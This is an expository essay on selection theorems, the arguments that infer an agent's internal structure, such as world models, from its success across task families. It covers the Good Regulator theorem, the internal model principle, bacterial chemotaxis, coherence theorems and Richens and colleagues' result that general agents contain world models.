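# Selection arguments: inferring an agent's internal structure from its success across many tasks

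## What is a selection argument?

A selection argument is an inference from what a system can do to what must be true of it inside. For example, an animal may find food in many habitats, or a trained program may win many games, usually because evolution or training removed the ones that failed. The arguer concludes that the survivor must have some internal property, such as a model of its surroundings, a memory of particular facts, or separate parts for separate jobs. Such arguments are appealing because few people can understand a bacterium's chemistry or the millions of numbers in a neural network, but anyone can check whether the system succeeds.

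### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels around a town with 40 junctions is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions based on what it observes and, if it has one, its goal. The robot's observations come from a camera, its goal is an address, and its actions are turns. Its policy is the rule that maps observations and goal to actions. Two robots with different circuitry have the same policy if they make the same turns in every situation.

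The owner might judge the robot on one fixed route, from the depot to the bakery, or on all 1,560 routes from one junction to another (40 starts times 39 destinations). The task family is the set of tasks on which the robot is judged, often with a weight for each task.

Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. If a perfect driver would arrive on time in 90% of trips and the robot manages 72%, the robot's regret is 18 percentage points. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses normalised regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the best achievable result, which here is 1 − 0.72/0.90 = 0.2. Zero means no policy could do better, and one means the robot never succeeds. For a whole family of tasks, it matters whether a limit on regret applies to the average or to the worst case. An average of 0.01 over 1,560 equally weighted routes allows total failure on 15 of them, while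 a worst-case limit of 0.01 rules out total failure on any route.

On the fixed route, the robot can manage with a recording of the twelve turns, plus a count of the turns already made if it can't read street signs. That count is internal state, or memory, which is whatever an agent keeps from its past that can affect its next action. When the owner switches to all 1,560 routes, the recording is useless at the first new address. The obvious remedy is a world model, which is information sufficient to predict, within a stated error, what follows from each action in each situation. For a town with reliable streets, the world model is a street map. If roads are sometimes blocked, it is a table of transition probabilities, the chances of each next state of the environment given the present state and the action taken.

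### The argument in three steps

1. A selection pressure, such as natural selection or training, keeps systems that score well on a task family and discards the others.
2. Any system that scores well on that family must have property P.
3. So the systems that remain have P.

A proof of step 2 is a selection theorem. For a small example, suppose the robot always arrives, on all 1,560 routes, and always by a route with the fewest streets. If a street joins A directly to B, the shortest route is that one street, so the robot gets there in a single turn. Conversely, if the robot gets from A to B in a single turn, that turn must lead from A to B, because the robot always arrives. The single-turn routes therefore show every pair of junctions that a street joins, and which turn to take. An outsider can use them to draw the street map from the policy of any robot this good. The proof doesn't depend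 on how the robot works, but it does require success on the whole family of routes, because perfect performance on the bakery run alone reveals almost nothing about the rest of the town.

Each step can fail in its own way. Step 1 fails if all twenty robots the owner chooses from are bad, because the best of them is still bad. It can also fail if the selection pressure is on tasks the theorem doesn't cover, for instance if nearly all customers order from the bakery. Or there may be no series of small improvements that leads from the robots on hand to a good one.

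At step 2, the theorem can be true and still not apply, because real streets close and cameras misread signs, or because the proof requires lower regret than the survivors ever reach. Step 3 is valid logic, and the usual mistake there is to change the meaning of P. For example, someone proves that a map can be read off the robot's turns and then claims that the robot has a map stored in it.

### What "must have" can mean

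There are two separate matters here, whether P is really required and in what sense the agent has it.

Much older theory proves only that P is sufficient for success, though it may seem to prove more. Nayebi points out that classical results in control show that an optimal controller can run on a world model, or on probabilities over hidden states, but not that it has to. A theorist can prove sufficiency by building one successful agent that has P, but proving necessity requires ruling out every successful agent that lacks it, including designs nobody has thought of. For example, a map is sufficient for getting to the bakery but not necessary, because a recording of the twelve turns also works. A map becomes necessary only when the agent must succeed at a larger family of tasks, and only to the extent that those tasks require it. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this sort can force an agent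 to draw a distinction that none of its goals test.

An agent can have P in stronger or weaker senses, as three robots illustrate. The robot with the recording behaves on its route as if it had a map, because it makes the turns a map-reader would make. This is the weakest conclusion, and many famous theorems establish nothing stronger. They show that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if it were maximising some quantity, whatever is going on inside it.

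We can draw a stronger conclusion about a robot that has a printed list of turns for each of the 1,560 routes, because its policy contains the information in a map. The theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices, supports this kind of conclusion. However, the list is only a look-up table, and no part of it resembles a street plan.

A third robot stores the streets as a network and works out each route from it, so its mechanism contains a map. The last two robots can make identical turns on every trip, so we can't tell them apart by watching them. Someone has to open them up, alter one stored street and see whether every route through that street changes.

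### Wentworth's programme

The name "selection theorem" comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposed such results as a way to find out what kind of thing an agent is. Part of his motivation came from biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. Chemical tags on molecules at its surface build up while the sugar concentration rises and fall back to a baseline when it levels off. The cell keeps swimming if the concentration is rising, but if it is falling, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and keeping a model of the world, but their equations are those of an ordinary dynamical system, with no part labelled "model". Wentworth wanted a principled way to get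 from those equations to the biologists' description.

Wentworth was looking for what he calls an agent's "type signature". In programming, a function's type specifies what kind of data it takes in and what kind it returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same type because both take a number and return a number. Wentworth extends the idea to cover representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation is the data structure of each component, for example whether the robot's knowledge of the town is a network of junctions or a pile of photographs. Interfaces are what the components pass to one another and to the world. Embedding is how this description relates to the physical system, such as which memory cells hold the network. Most theorems, he says, assume some of the type signature and derive another part.

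Wentworth considers natural selection, machine-learning training and economic profitability as selection processes. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction by a user called adamk, adds a designer who keeps some prototypes and scraps others. Wentworth allows the theorems to describe the best systems, or most of the good ones, without mentioning selection. As one direction for new work, he asks whether somebody can turn the observation that organisms which stay in one place don't usually evolve brains into a general theorem.

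DragonGod, who reviewed the essay on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, argued that "agent" is too narrow a word for the programme's subject. A language model that has only been trained to predict text is powerful but fits the usual picture of an agent badly. DragonGod wanted theorems about "artifacts" instead, meaning any product of optimisation, such as a brain, a trained network, the quicksort algorithm, or the digits of √2 that Newton's method produces.

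A classic result about sorting is the model for this kind of argument. A program that sorts n items by comparing pairs must distinguish n! possible orders, and k yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k. Five items have 120 possible orders and six comparisons can distinguish at most 64, so every such program needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case, however it is written. A selection theorem aims to show this kind of necessity, which doesn't depend on agency. Without agency, though, the wider programme loses some of its results, because the best-known theorems on Wentworth's list are about bets and trades and don't apply to a system that never chooses.

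### Coherence theorems

Those theorems are called coherence theorems. The simplest is the Dutch book argument. Suppose the delivery robot assigns probability 0.51 to a bridge being open and also 0.51 to its being closed, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. It will then pay 51 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the bridge is open, and the same for a ticket worth one dollar if it is closed. If a bookmaker sells it both, the robot pays $1.02 for tickets that will return exactly $1, whatever the state of the bridge. (The numbers are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.) In general, call the two probabilities a and b. If a + b is more than 1, the bookmaker sells the robot both tickets. If it is less than 1, the bookmaker buys both from the robot, which collects a + b and pays out 1. The robot avoids a sure loss only if a + b = 1, as the probability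 calculus requires.

Similar traps exist for preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor who prefers job contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges 20 dollars for each swap, from A to C, C to B and B back to A. After three swaps the professor holds the original contract and is 60 dollars poorer. Gustafsson grants that someone who foresees all three offers can stop after the first, so he rearranges them. The professor holds A and can pay a small fee now to keep it for good. Declining leads to an offer of B, and declining that leads to an offer of C. A professor who reasons backwards sees that at the last step they would swap A for C. One step earlier, they would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first choice is then between B and A minus the fee. Because the professor prefers A to B by more than the fee, they pay to keep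 A, though they could have kept it for free by declining every offer.

In both cases the agent has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, the value it puts on each outcome weighted by the outcome's probability. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none of them states it. The Dutch book argument constrains beliefs but not preferences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility from four axioms and does not involve dominated strategies.

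Completeness, one of the four axioms, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This is a gap in its preferences, since an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. An agent with such a gap can't be represented as maximising expected utility. But it can avoid every trap that exploits the gap by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to Thornley, makes the general claim more precise and also finds it false.

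Gustafsson defends completeness on the principle that only the options still open should bear on a choice, a principle that forbids Thornley's rule about past refusals. That may be right as an account of rationality, but it matters less for a selection argument, because a process that removes agents for losing money would not remove one that avoids the loss by remembering what it refused.

Wentworth had met the same difficulty in financial markets. An ideal market doesn't act like a single maximiser of expected utility, although the usual argument implies that it should, because nobody can reliably extract free money from it. In the AXRP interview, he describes a market whose traders together go from 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one for the other depends on how they got there, because some paths leave more of the wealth with people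 who like Apple. The market therefore has internal state, which the theorems had implicitly assumed it lacked. Wentworth instead treats the market as a committee of maximisers, though he says in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) that he has proved only the version without probabilities.

He also has a more basic complaint, that a coherence theorem shows a better strategy exists but not that selection has a process capable of finding it. The Kelly criterion, a result about repeated betting, comes closer to being about selection itself, because it describes which gamblers do best in the long run without assuming what a gambler ought to want. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, a gambler who stakes everything on each toss has the highest expected wealth but a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten tosses. A gambler who stakes 20% each time maximises the expected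 logarithm of wealth, which grows at about 2% a toss. With probability 1, no other rule does better in the long run.

Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, observes that most existing theorems concern the optimum, while evolution and training reach only "broad" optima, which are surrounded by other decent designs. He expects the important theorems to be about broad optima and whether the systems found there have separate parts for modelling, goals and search.

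Adam Shimi's *Epistemic Strategies of Selection Theorems* (2021) explains why theorems about an agent's internal structure are much harder to get than theorems about its behaviour. Shimi separates a selection criterion, such as never accepting a sure loss, from a selection mechanism, such as natural selection. Theorists tend to start with the property they want and look for a criterion that guarantees it, but the properties they get this way all concern how the agent acts or what it is able to do. Shimi thinks that theorems about internal structure require studying the mechanism, and that they can't give certainty, because any mechanism will sometimes select an ad hoc system that does well without the expected structure. The most such a theorem can show is that most of the selected systems have that structure. Requiring success in a wider range of environments makes a theorem easier to prove,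 since there are more situations in which an agent without the property could fail, but it also makes the theorem harder to apply, since more conditions must hold in the real world.

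## Does controlling a system well require a model of it?

Engineers who want to control a complicated system, such as the air traffic around New York, usually start by building a model of it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that a model is necessary, but they proved something much weaker. They also claimed that a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive must learn by forming a model of its surroundings. Their result, the Good Regulator theorem, still matters in neuroscience, where Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, counts it among the foundations of theories that treat the brain as a predictor.

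### The Good Regulator theorem

The theorem involves three variables, which a heated greenhouse can illustrate. S is the state of the system, here the weather on a given night. R is the regulator's action, such as turning on the heater. Z is the outcome, the temperature inside, which S and R together determine. The regulator's policy is a table of the probabilities p(R|S) of each action in each state.

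Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where lower is better. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. They chose it because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Entropy is an odd measure of success, since a greenhouse that is always at 90 degrees gets a perfect score. Still, most regulators need a narrow spread of outcomes as well as the right average.

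Suppose nights are cold or mild with equal probability. On mild nights the greenhouse stays at 20 degrees without heating. On cold nights it reaches 20 degrees with the heater on and falls to 10 with the heater off. A regulator that tosses a coin on cold nights gets 20 degrees three-quarters of the time and 10 degrees the rest, so the temperature has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold nights, the entropy is zero.

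The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ in the same state, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. Then it could take the action with the more common outcome more often. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore only randomise between actions with the same outcome, such as turning on one of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby regard that remaining randomness as unnecessary complexity and remove it by having the regulator always use the same heater. The action of the simplest optimal regulator is then a deterministic function of the system's state, R = h(S).

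The theorem doesn't show that the regulator has a model in any ordinary sense. Suppose the greenhouse also has an insulated cover that keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A regulator that closes the cover every night has an outcome entropy of zero and no randomness, so it is one of the simplest optimal regulators. Its action is a function of the weather only in the trivial sense that a constant is a function, so it doesn't need a thermometer, and nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

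In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. One of his objections is that a regulator counts as a model even if it only copies the state to its output. Another is that the regulator has perfect information about the state S from the start, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that gets information about the causes of disturbances, but their proof lets it choose an action for each state directly.

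Conant and Ashby knew that "model" is hard to define. They discuss a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, maps of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and subway maps that are accurate only about the connections, and they find no natural point at which something stops being a model. They also concede that an author could make almost any claim like theirs true by adjusting the definitions. The definition they chose is so broad that it includes the regulator with the cover.

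### The internal model principle

In 1976, the control theorists B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published a stronger result, the internal model principle. It applies to controllers that react to error, which is the gap between where a system is and where it should be.

Let x be the greenhouse's temperature error, u the effect of a heating and cooling unit, and d a constant disturbance, such as heat from a compost heap. Suppose the error changes at the rate x′ = −x + u + d, with d = 1. Without control (u = 0), the greenhouse settles one degree too warm.

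The simplest remedy is proportional control, which pushes back in proportion to the error. With a gain of 9, u = −9x, so x′ = −10x + 1 and the temperature stops changing at x = 0.1. A gain of 99 reduces the error to 0.01. No finite gain removes it, because at zero error the controller would do nothing and the compost would warm the greenhouse again.

Now add an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of past error. Call the total w, let it grow at the rate w′ = 9x, and set u = −9x − w. The system can only come to rest where w has stopped changing, which means x = 0. For x to stay at zero, w must then equal d, so the total settles at exactly 1. (The system does come to rest, because the two equations combine to x″ = −10x′ − 9x, whose solutions die away like e^(−t) and e^(−9t).)

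A controller could also remove the error without an integrator by applying a fixed u = −1, but only while everything stays as the designer measured it. If the cooling unit weakens to 80% of its strength, the fixed command leaves an error of 0.2. With the integrator, w climbs to 1.25 and the error still goes to zero. This is why robustness matters to the principle, which Wonham (2018) states in two parts in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. If a controller works from error alone and regulates perfectly, it must contain an internal model. And if regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change, the controller must both work from error and contain an internal model.

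The integrator is a model of the disturbance in a precise but narrow sense. A constant disturbance obeys d′ = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same equation, w′ = 0, and an observer can read the size of the disturbance from its value. If the compost instead gets steadily hotter, so that d = t, the single integrator leaves a permanent error of 1/9, and removing it takes a second integrator. A daily cycle of warming and cooling requires an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. In each case the controller reproduces how the disturbance behaves. Nothing in it corresponds to the −x term, which describes how the greenhouse loses heat, so the controller regulates the greenhouse successfully without being a model of it.

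Wonham's general proof uses only sets and functions. While the error is zero, a controller that works from error gets no new information, so its next state depends only on its present one, yet it must keep up with a changing outside world. If two different outside states went with the same controller state, the controller would behave identically from then on in both cases. Wonham rules this out by assuming detectability, which means that any two different outside states eventually lead to different controller states. So each outside state has its own controller state, and the controller's states change in step with the world's.

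In *The Internal Model Principle*, which explains this proof, Alfred Harwood points out that the assumptions are strong. He reads detectability as a labelling rule that counts two outside states as one if the difference between them never affects the controller. He finds it harder to motivate the other main assumption, that the controller runs on its own whenever the error is zero. This assumption excludes any controller that also measures the disturbance directly, such as a greenhouse controller with a thermometer in the compost.

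Conant and Ashby thought it was better to measure the disturbance directly. In their example, a cow hit by a blast of icy air starts to generate heat when its skin feels the cold, before its blood temperature drops. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation in the outcome must remain. They were right that such a regulator can't react until an error occurs, but the error from a constant disturbance need not last, as the integrator shows.

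As Ruffini explains, the classical principle is also limited to linear systems, like the greenhouse equation above. Nonlinear systems require further assumptions, and no equally complete version is generally available for them.

### An integrator in a bacterium

*E. coli*, the sugar-seeking bacterium that interested Wentworth, has to solve a control problem of this kind. When the concentration jumps to a new level and stays there, the activity of the cell's receptors changes briefly and then returns to its old value. Biologists call this perfect adaptation. Without it, a cell in rich surroundings would have a permanently altered signal and respond poorly to further changes. Experiments have shown that adaptation stays precise even when the amounts of the proteins involved change a lot.

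Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, traced this robustness to an integrator. They analysed Barkai and Leibler's mathematical model of the cell's signalling and showed that integral control is part of its structure. In simplified form, one enzyme adds methyl groups to the receptors at a constant rate r, and another removes them at a rate bA, where A is the receptors' activity. The number of methyl groups, m, therefore changes at the rate m′ = r − bA. It is steady only when A = r/b, which doesn't depend on the sugar concentration. This number corresponds to w in the greenhouse example. It adds up past departures from the resting activity until it offsets the new sugar level. A change in the enzymes can alter the resting activity, but the cell still returns to it after the sugar level changes.

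Yi and colleagues also argue that some form of integral control is necessary for robust perfect adaptation, which makes this case a real selection argument. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* (Sontag, 2003) proves a related result that suits cells better because it requires neither robustness nor a separate controller. In a bacterium, it is hard to say which molecules are the controller. Sontag shows that if a system adapts to a class of signals and meets a condition he calls signal detection, it must contain a subsystem that can generate those signals. For a constant signal, that subsystem only needs to hold a value steady. The bacterium's internal model is therefore tiny, consisting of a chemical record of the sugar level and the assumption that the level will stay the same.

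The weak point of the argument is that it assumes perfect adaptation. *E. coli* needs to find food, and a small leftover error may not matter. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. In the greenhouse, proportional control with a gain of 999 leaves an error of only 0.001 and contains no model. High gain has its own drawbacks, so evolution may well favor integrators, but that conclusion would rest on those drawbacks rather than on the internal model principle.

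### Wentworth's repair

The internal model principle relies on restricting what information the controller receives. Wentworth repairs the Good Regulator theorem in a similar way, by restricting what information the regulator can keep.

He first removes the regulator's direct access to the state S. The regulator instead receives an observation X, which may or may not reveal S. If X determines S exactly, Conant and Ashby's proof still holds, and the regulator's action is a function of S even though the regulator only receives X.

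If X leaves some doubt about S, the best action depends only on the posterior P(S|X), the probability of each state given the observation. Wentworth also replaces low entropy with high expected utility in this step. A regulator with no needless variation therefore acts the same way after any two observations with the same posterior, as if it computed the posterior and chose its action from that alone. This still describes only the regulator's behaviour, because a look-up table from observations to actions could do the same.

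To draw a conclusion about what the regulator contains, Wentworth splits its information into two batches. The first, X, arrives early, and the regulator keeps a summary of it, M. It later receives Y, which determines how much each action is worth, and must then choose an action using only M and Y.

A delivery robot hears a report each morning about whether a bridge will be open. In the afternoon it receives an address across the river. Trying the bridge takes 12 minutes. If the bridge is closed, the robot must then take a detour of L minutes, where L depends on the address. If p is the probability that the bridge is open, trying it takes 12 + (1 − p)L minutes on average, while going straight to the detour takes L. So trying the bridge is faster on average if p is more than 12/L.

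Suppose the possible reports leave p at 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2. If every address has a detour of 24 minutes, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot only has to remember "bridge" or "detour". If another address has a detour of 15 minutes, its threshold is 0.8. The robot should try the bridge for that address if p is 0.9 but not if it is 0.6, so it now has to distinguish all three values. It doesn't need to remember whether the 0.6 came from the radio or from a passing cyclist, because the source doesn't affect which route it should take to any address.

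The general proof has the same two halves:

1. Call the set of games rich enough if, for any two different posteriors, some value of Y makes different actions optimal. An optimal regulator must then keep different summaries for observations with different posteriors. If it kept the same summary for both, it would act alike in the game that separates them, and one of those actions would be wrong.
2. Suppose that the regulator also keeps as little information as it can while remaining optimal. Two observations with the same posterior have the same best action in every game, so it keeps the same summary for both.

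Together these mean that M distinguishes exactly the cases that the posterior distinguishes. The regulator must store the posterior, but it can encode it in any way. Only the second half requires the limit on memory. Without that limit, the robot could keep a recording of the whole morning broadcast, which would contain the posterior along with much other information.

This theorem does establish something about the regulator's internal state, and its strength comes from the variety of games. It doesn't show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments, though one reader of Wentworth's essay took it as close to a proof. The theorem assumes exact optimality and the smallest possible memory, and training guarantees neither. What the regulator must store is also less than a world model. The robot must remember how likely the bridge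 is to be open, but the theorem doesn't require it to store what happens when it tries to cross.

Wentworth was unsure whether the middle part of his repair, in which the regulator acts only on the posterior, also holds for Conant and Ashby's original aim of low entropy. A regulator can maximize expected utility by finding the best action for each observation separately, but it can't minimize entropy this way. If two observations are equally common, and the greenhouse is always at 10 degrees after one and always at 30 after the other, the temperature has zero entropy after each observation but one bit overall.

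Harwood closed this gap in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). Suppose a regulator randomises between two actions after some observation. Its distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and strictly greater if the parts differ. So always taking one of the two actions gives lower entropy than randomising, unless both actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The same argument applies when a regulator acts differently after two observations that give the same posterior, since this is like randomising after a single observation. Harwood's proof also allows chance to affect the outcome after the regulator has acted.

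Harwood notes that his result concerns a regulator's inputs and outputs, and that in some set-ups a good regulator may respond to every observation in the same way. (A 2025 regulator theorem by Virgo and colleagues starts instead from what an observer can attribute to the regulator.) A commenter on Harwood's essay objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything and falls outside the theorem. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model and that he did not have thermostats in mind. The theorem may help explain optimisation, but it gives no reason to expect a model inside any particular device.

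Ruffini tries to avoid both linearity and probabilities over states. He treats the world and the regulator as computer programs and measures the complexity of the world's output by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A regulator is good if switching it on makes the output simpler. If it reduces the complexity by Δ bits and shares M bits of information with the world, the probability of that pair of programs, given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(M−Δ). Ruffini concludes that a regulator that greatly reduces complexity very probably shares information with its world. However, the bound applies to one pair at a time. The greenhouse regulator that always closes the cover shares almost nothing with the weather, but closing it works for a huge number of possible weather patterns, and their small probabilities can add up.

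### How much one optimal policy reveals

All these results concern whether a regulator has a model. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) instead ask how much someone can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single task in it.

The environment has n states and m actions. Each combination of state and action has n transition probabilities, which must add up to 1, so n − 1 of them are free and the environment has nm(n − 1) free parameters in total. The agent always observes the current state and has one fixed action for each state, which gives mⁿ possible policies. Its task is to maximize reward, which depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. The observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which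 policy is optimal.

The proof shows that grouping the possible environments by their optimal policy divides them into mⁿ parts of equal volume, one for each policy. Take any environment and any two policies, and in each state where the policies differ, swap the consequences of their two actions. The second policy now has exactly the effects the first had before, so if the first was optimal in the old environment, the second is optimal in the new one. The swap therefore matches the environments where one policy is optimal with those where the other is, without changing their volume. Ties don't affect the count, because environments with more than one optimal policy have a total volume of zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore leaves 1/mⁿ of the original possibilities, a gain of exactly log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

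The smallest interesting case has two states, one good and one bad, and two actions. The four unknowns are the probabilities of reaching the good state from each state with each action. In each state, the best policy takes the action more likely to lead to the good state. An observer who learns the policy learns which action is better in each state, which is two bits. They can't tell whether the two actions work 90% and 80% of the time, or 20% and 10%.

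With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy conveys about 46 bits, enough to rule out all but one in 95 trillion of the possible environments. But the environment has 1,900 free parameters, and recording one independent yes-or-no fact about each would take 1,900 bits.

The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted or average rewards, and even if it looks only one step ahead, as long as it might start in any state. The agent must be exactly optimal, and Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal agents, random policies and agents with memory for later work. The prior needn't be uniform, but it must not favour any action over another. Someone who already had a good idea of which actions work would learn less from the policy.

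These bits also needn't correspond to anything like knowledge inside the agent. "Always take action 3" is one of the 95 trillion policies, and a jammed switch could carry it out, yet learning that it is optimal conveys the same 46 bits as learning that any other policy is. The observer gets the information by combining the policy with the fact that it is optimal, and that fact may come from the selection process that kept this agent rather than another.

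Choosing the reward cleverly would not help either. There are only mⁿ policies of this kind, so one policy can convey at most n log₂ m bits, and an agent that is optimal for one task already reveals as much as its policy can convey. An agent that accepts many goals can have a different policy for each, so its behaviour can reveal far more about the transition probabilities.

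## Why does success at many goals require knowing how the world responds?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can watch a sufficiently capable agent with many goals choose between them can calculate its environment's transition probabilities, within a known margin of error.

Their theorem bears on an old dispute in AI about whether an intelligent agent needs a model of the world. A model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will do and plans with those predictions, while a model-free agent learns directly which actions tend to work. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can react to its surroundings without representing them. Researchers have since built model-free agents that are good at a wide range of tasks. Richens and colleagues argue that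 any agent with sufficiently general skills must have acquired a model, even if its designers never intended it to.

### The goals and the theorem

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent always observes the current state. For any two states, some series of actions must have a chance of taking the agent from one to the other, so the environment can't contain an inescapable pit.

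The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of such sub-goals in a fixed order. If a sub-goal requires a result at the next step and it doesn't occur, the agent fails the whole list. A composite goal consists of several lists, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. Its goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a broken machine, through a series of steps that must all work, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer.

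The agent's failure rate, δ, is a worst-case limit on its normalised regret. For every goal up to depth d, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. The agent must also be deterministic, but it can have any design or training, and its preferences don't have to obey any axioms.

An observer who knows the policy of such an agent can estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

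√( 2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The possible error shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals or fails less often.

### Betting on a gate

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes has to push open a gate that sticks. When it pushes from the lane, it gets into the courtyard with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays where it is. An observer who doesn't know this number can find it by giving the robot a goal with two alternatives:

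- flash the lamp now, then push the gate ten times and get through at most six times; or
- sound the horn now, then push the gate ten times and get through more than six times.

The lamp and the horn only show which alternative the robot is attempting. The robot has to choose one alternative to try first, and that choice amounts to a guess about how often the gate will open.

The bet depends on nothing except the gate. After getting through, the robot has to return to the lane for the next push, and it may lose its way. But every attempt to return has some chance of working and the goal has no time limit, so a robot that keeps trying gets back with probability 1. The only uncertainty is the number of successful pushes, which has a binomial distribution. The observer now repeats the question with other thresholds k in place of six:

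| Threshold k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 |

An optimal robot changes its bet between k = 6 and k = 7. The observer divides the midpoint, 6.5, by the ten pushes and estimates the probability at 0.65. With 100 pushes, the chance of more than 69 successes is 0.549 and the chance of at most 70 is 0.538, so the robot changes its bet between 69 and 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The method works because the best bet changes at the median number of successes, which differs from the mean by at most one. Since the mean for n pushes is n times p, the error for a perfect agent shrinks in proportion to 1/n. By halving the range of thresholds each time, the observer can find the change among 100 pushes in seven questions.

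Each push takes two sub-goals, one for pushing from the lane and one for where the robot ends up. With the opening signal, n pushes make a goal of depth 2n + 1. Ten pushes therefore have depth 21, for which the theorem allows a perfect agent's estimate to be off by 0.145, and 100 pushes have depth 201, for which it allows 0.046. The actual errors were 0.05 and 0.005. (Strictly, the proof of this bound uses the first threshold at which the agent bets "at most", without taking the midpoint, and here that gives exactly 0.7 both times. For estimates that use the midpoint, Richens and colleagues derive a separate approximate bound, which is about 0.03 for a perfect agent and 100 pushes.)

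The theorem's bound is looser because it must also cover agents that make mistakes. A robot with failure rate δ may bet on the less likely side if that side's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. Since the two chances add up to 1, its chosen side must have a chance of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is one third for δ = 0.5. With ten pushes, a robot with that failure rate can bet either way at k = 6 and k = 7, so its first "at most" bet may come at 6, 7 or 8. With 100 pushes, it may come anywhere from 68 to 72. This range is wider, but as a fraction of the number of pushes it is narrower, at 0.68–0.72 compared with 0.6–0.8.

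A standard inequality gives the general bound. The chance that a random quantity lies t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same is true below the mean. If the robot first bets "at most" at a threshold t standard deviations from the mean, then (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) can't be more than 1/(1 + t²), which simplifies to t ≤ 1/√(1 − δ). The number of successes has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), so multiplying by the largest possible t and dividing by n gives a maximum error of √(p(1 − p)/(n(1 − δ))). This is the theorem's bound, written in terms of pushes instead of goal depth.

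According to this formula, even a very unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it stays within its failure rate on deep enough goals. To guarantee an estimate within 0.05 for this gate, the observer needs 84 pushes from a perfect robot and 840 from one that succeeds a tenth as often as it could. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the gate opened only 6% of the time, all ten pushes would most likely fail, so the robot would make the same ten-push bets as if the gate were locked. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that sometimes fails or handles only goals of limited depth may need only a sparse model of the more common transitions.

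### Why immediate goals are not enough

The bound guarantees nothing when the goal depth is 1, because it then divides by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore proved separately that an agent can be perfect at all goals about the immediate next state without knowing any transition probability.

If, in each state, every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal for any goal about the next state. Any choices the observer sees are therefore consistent with such an environment, where a particular transition could have any probability from 0 to 1. So the observer can't use those choices to narrow down the transition's probability at all.

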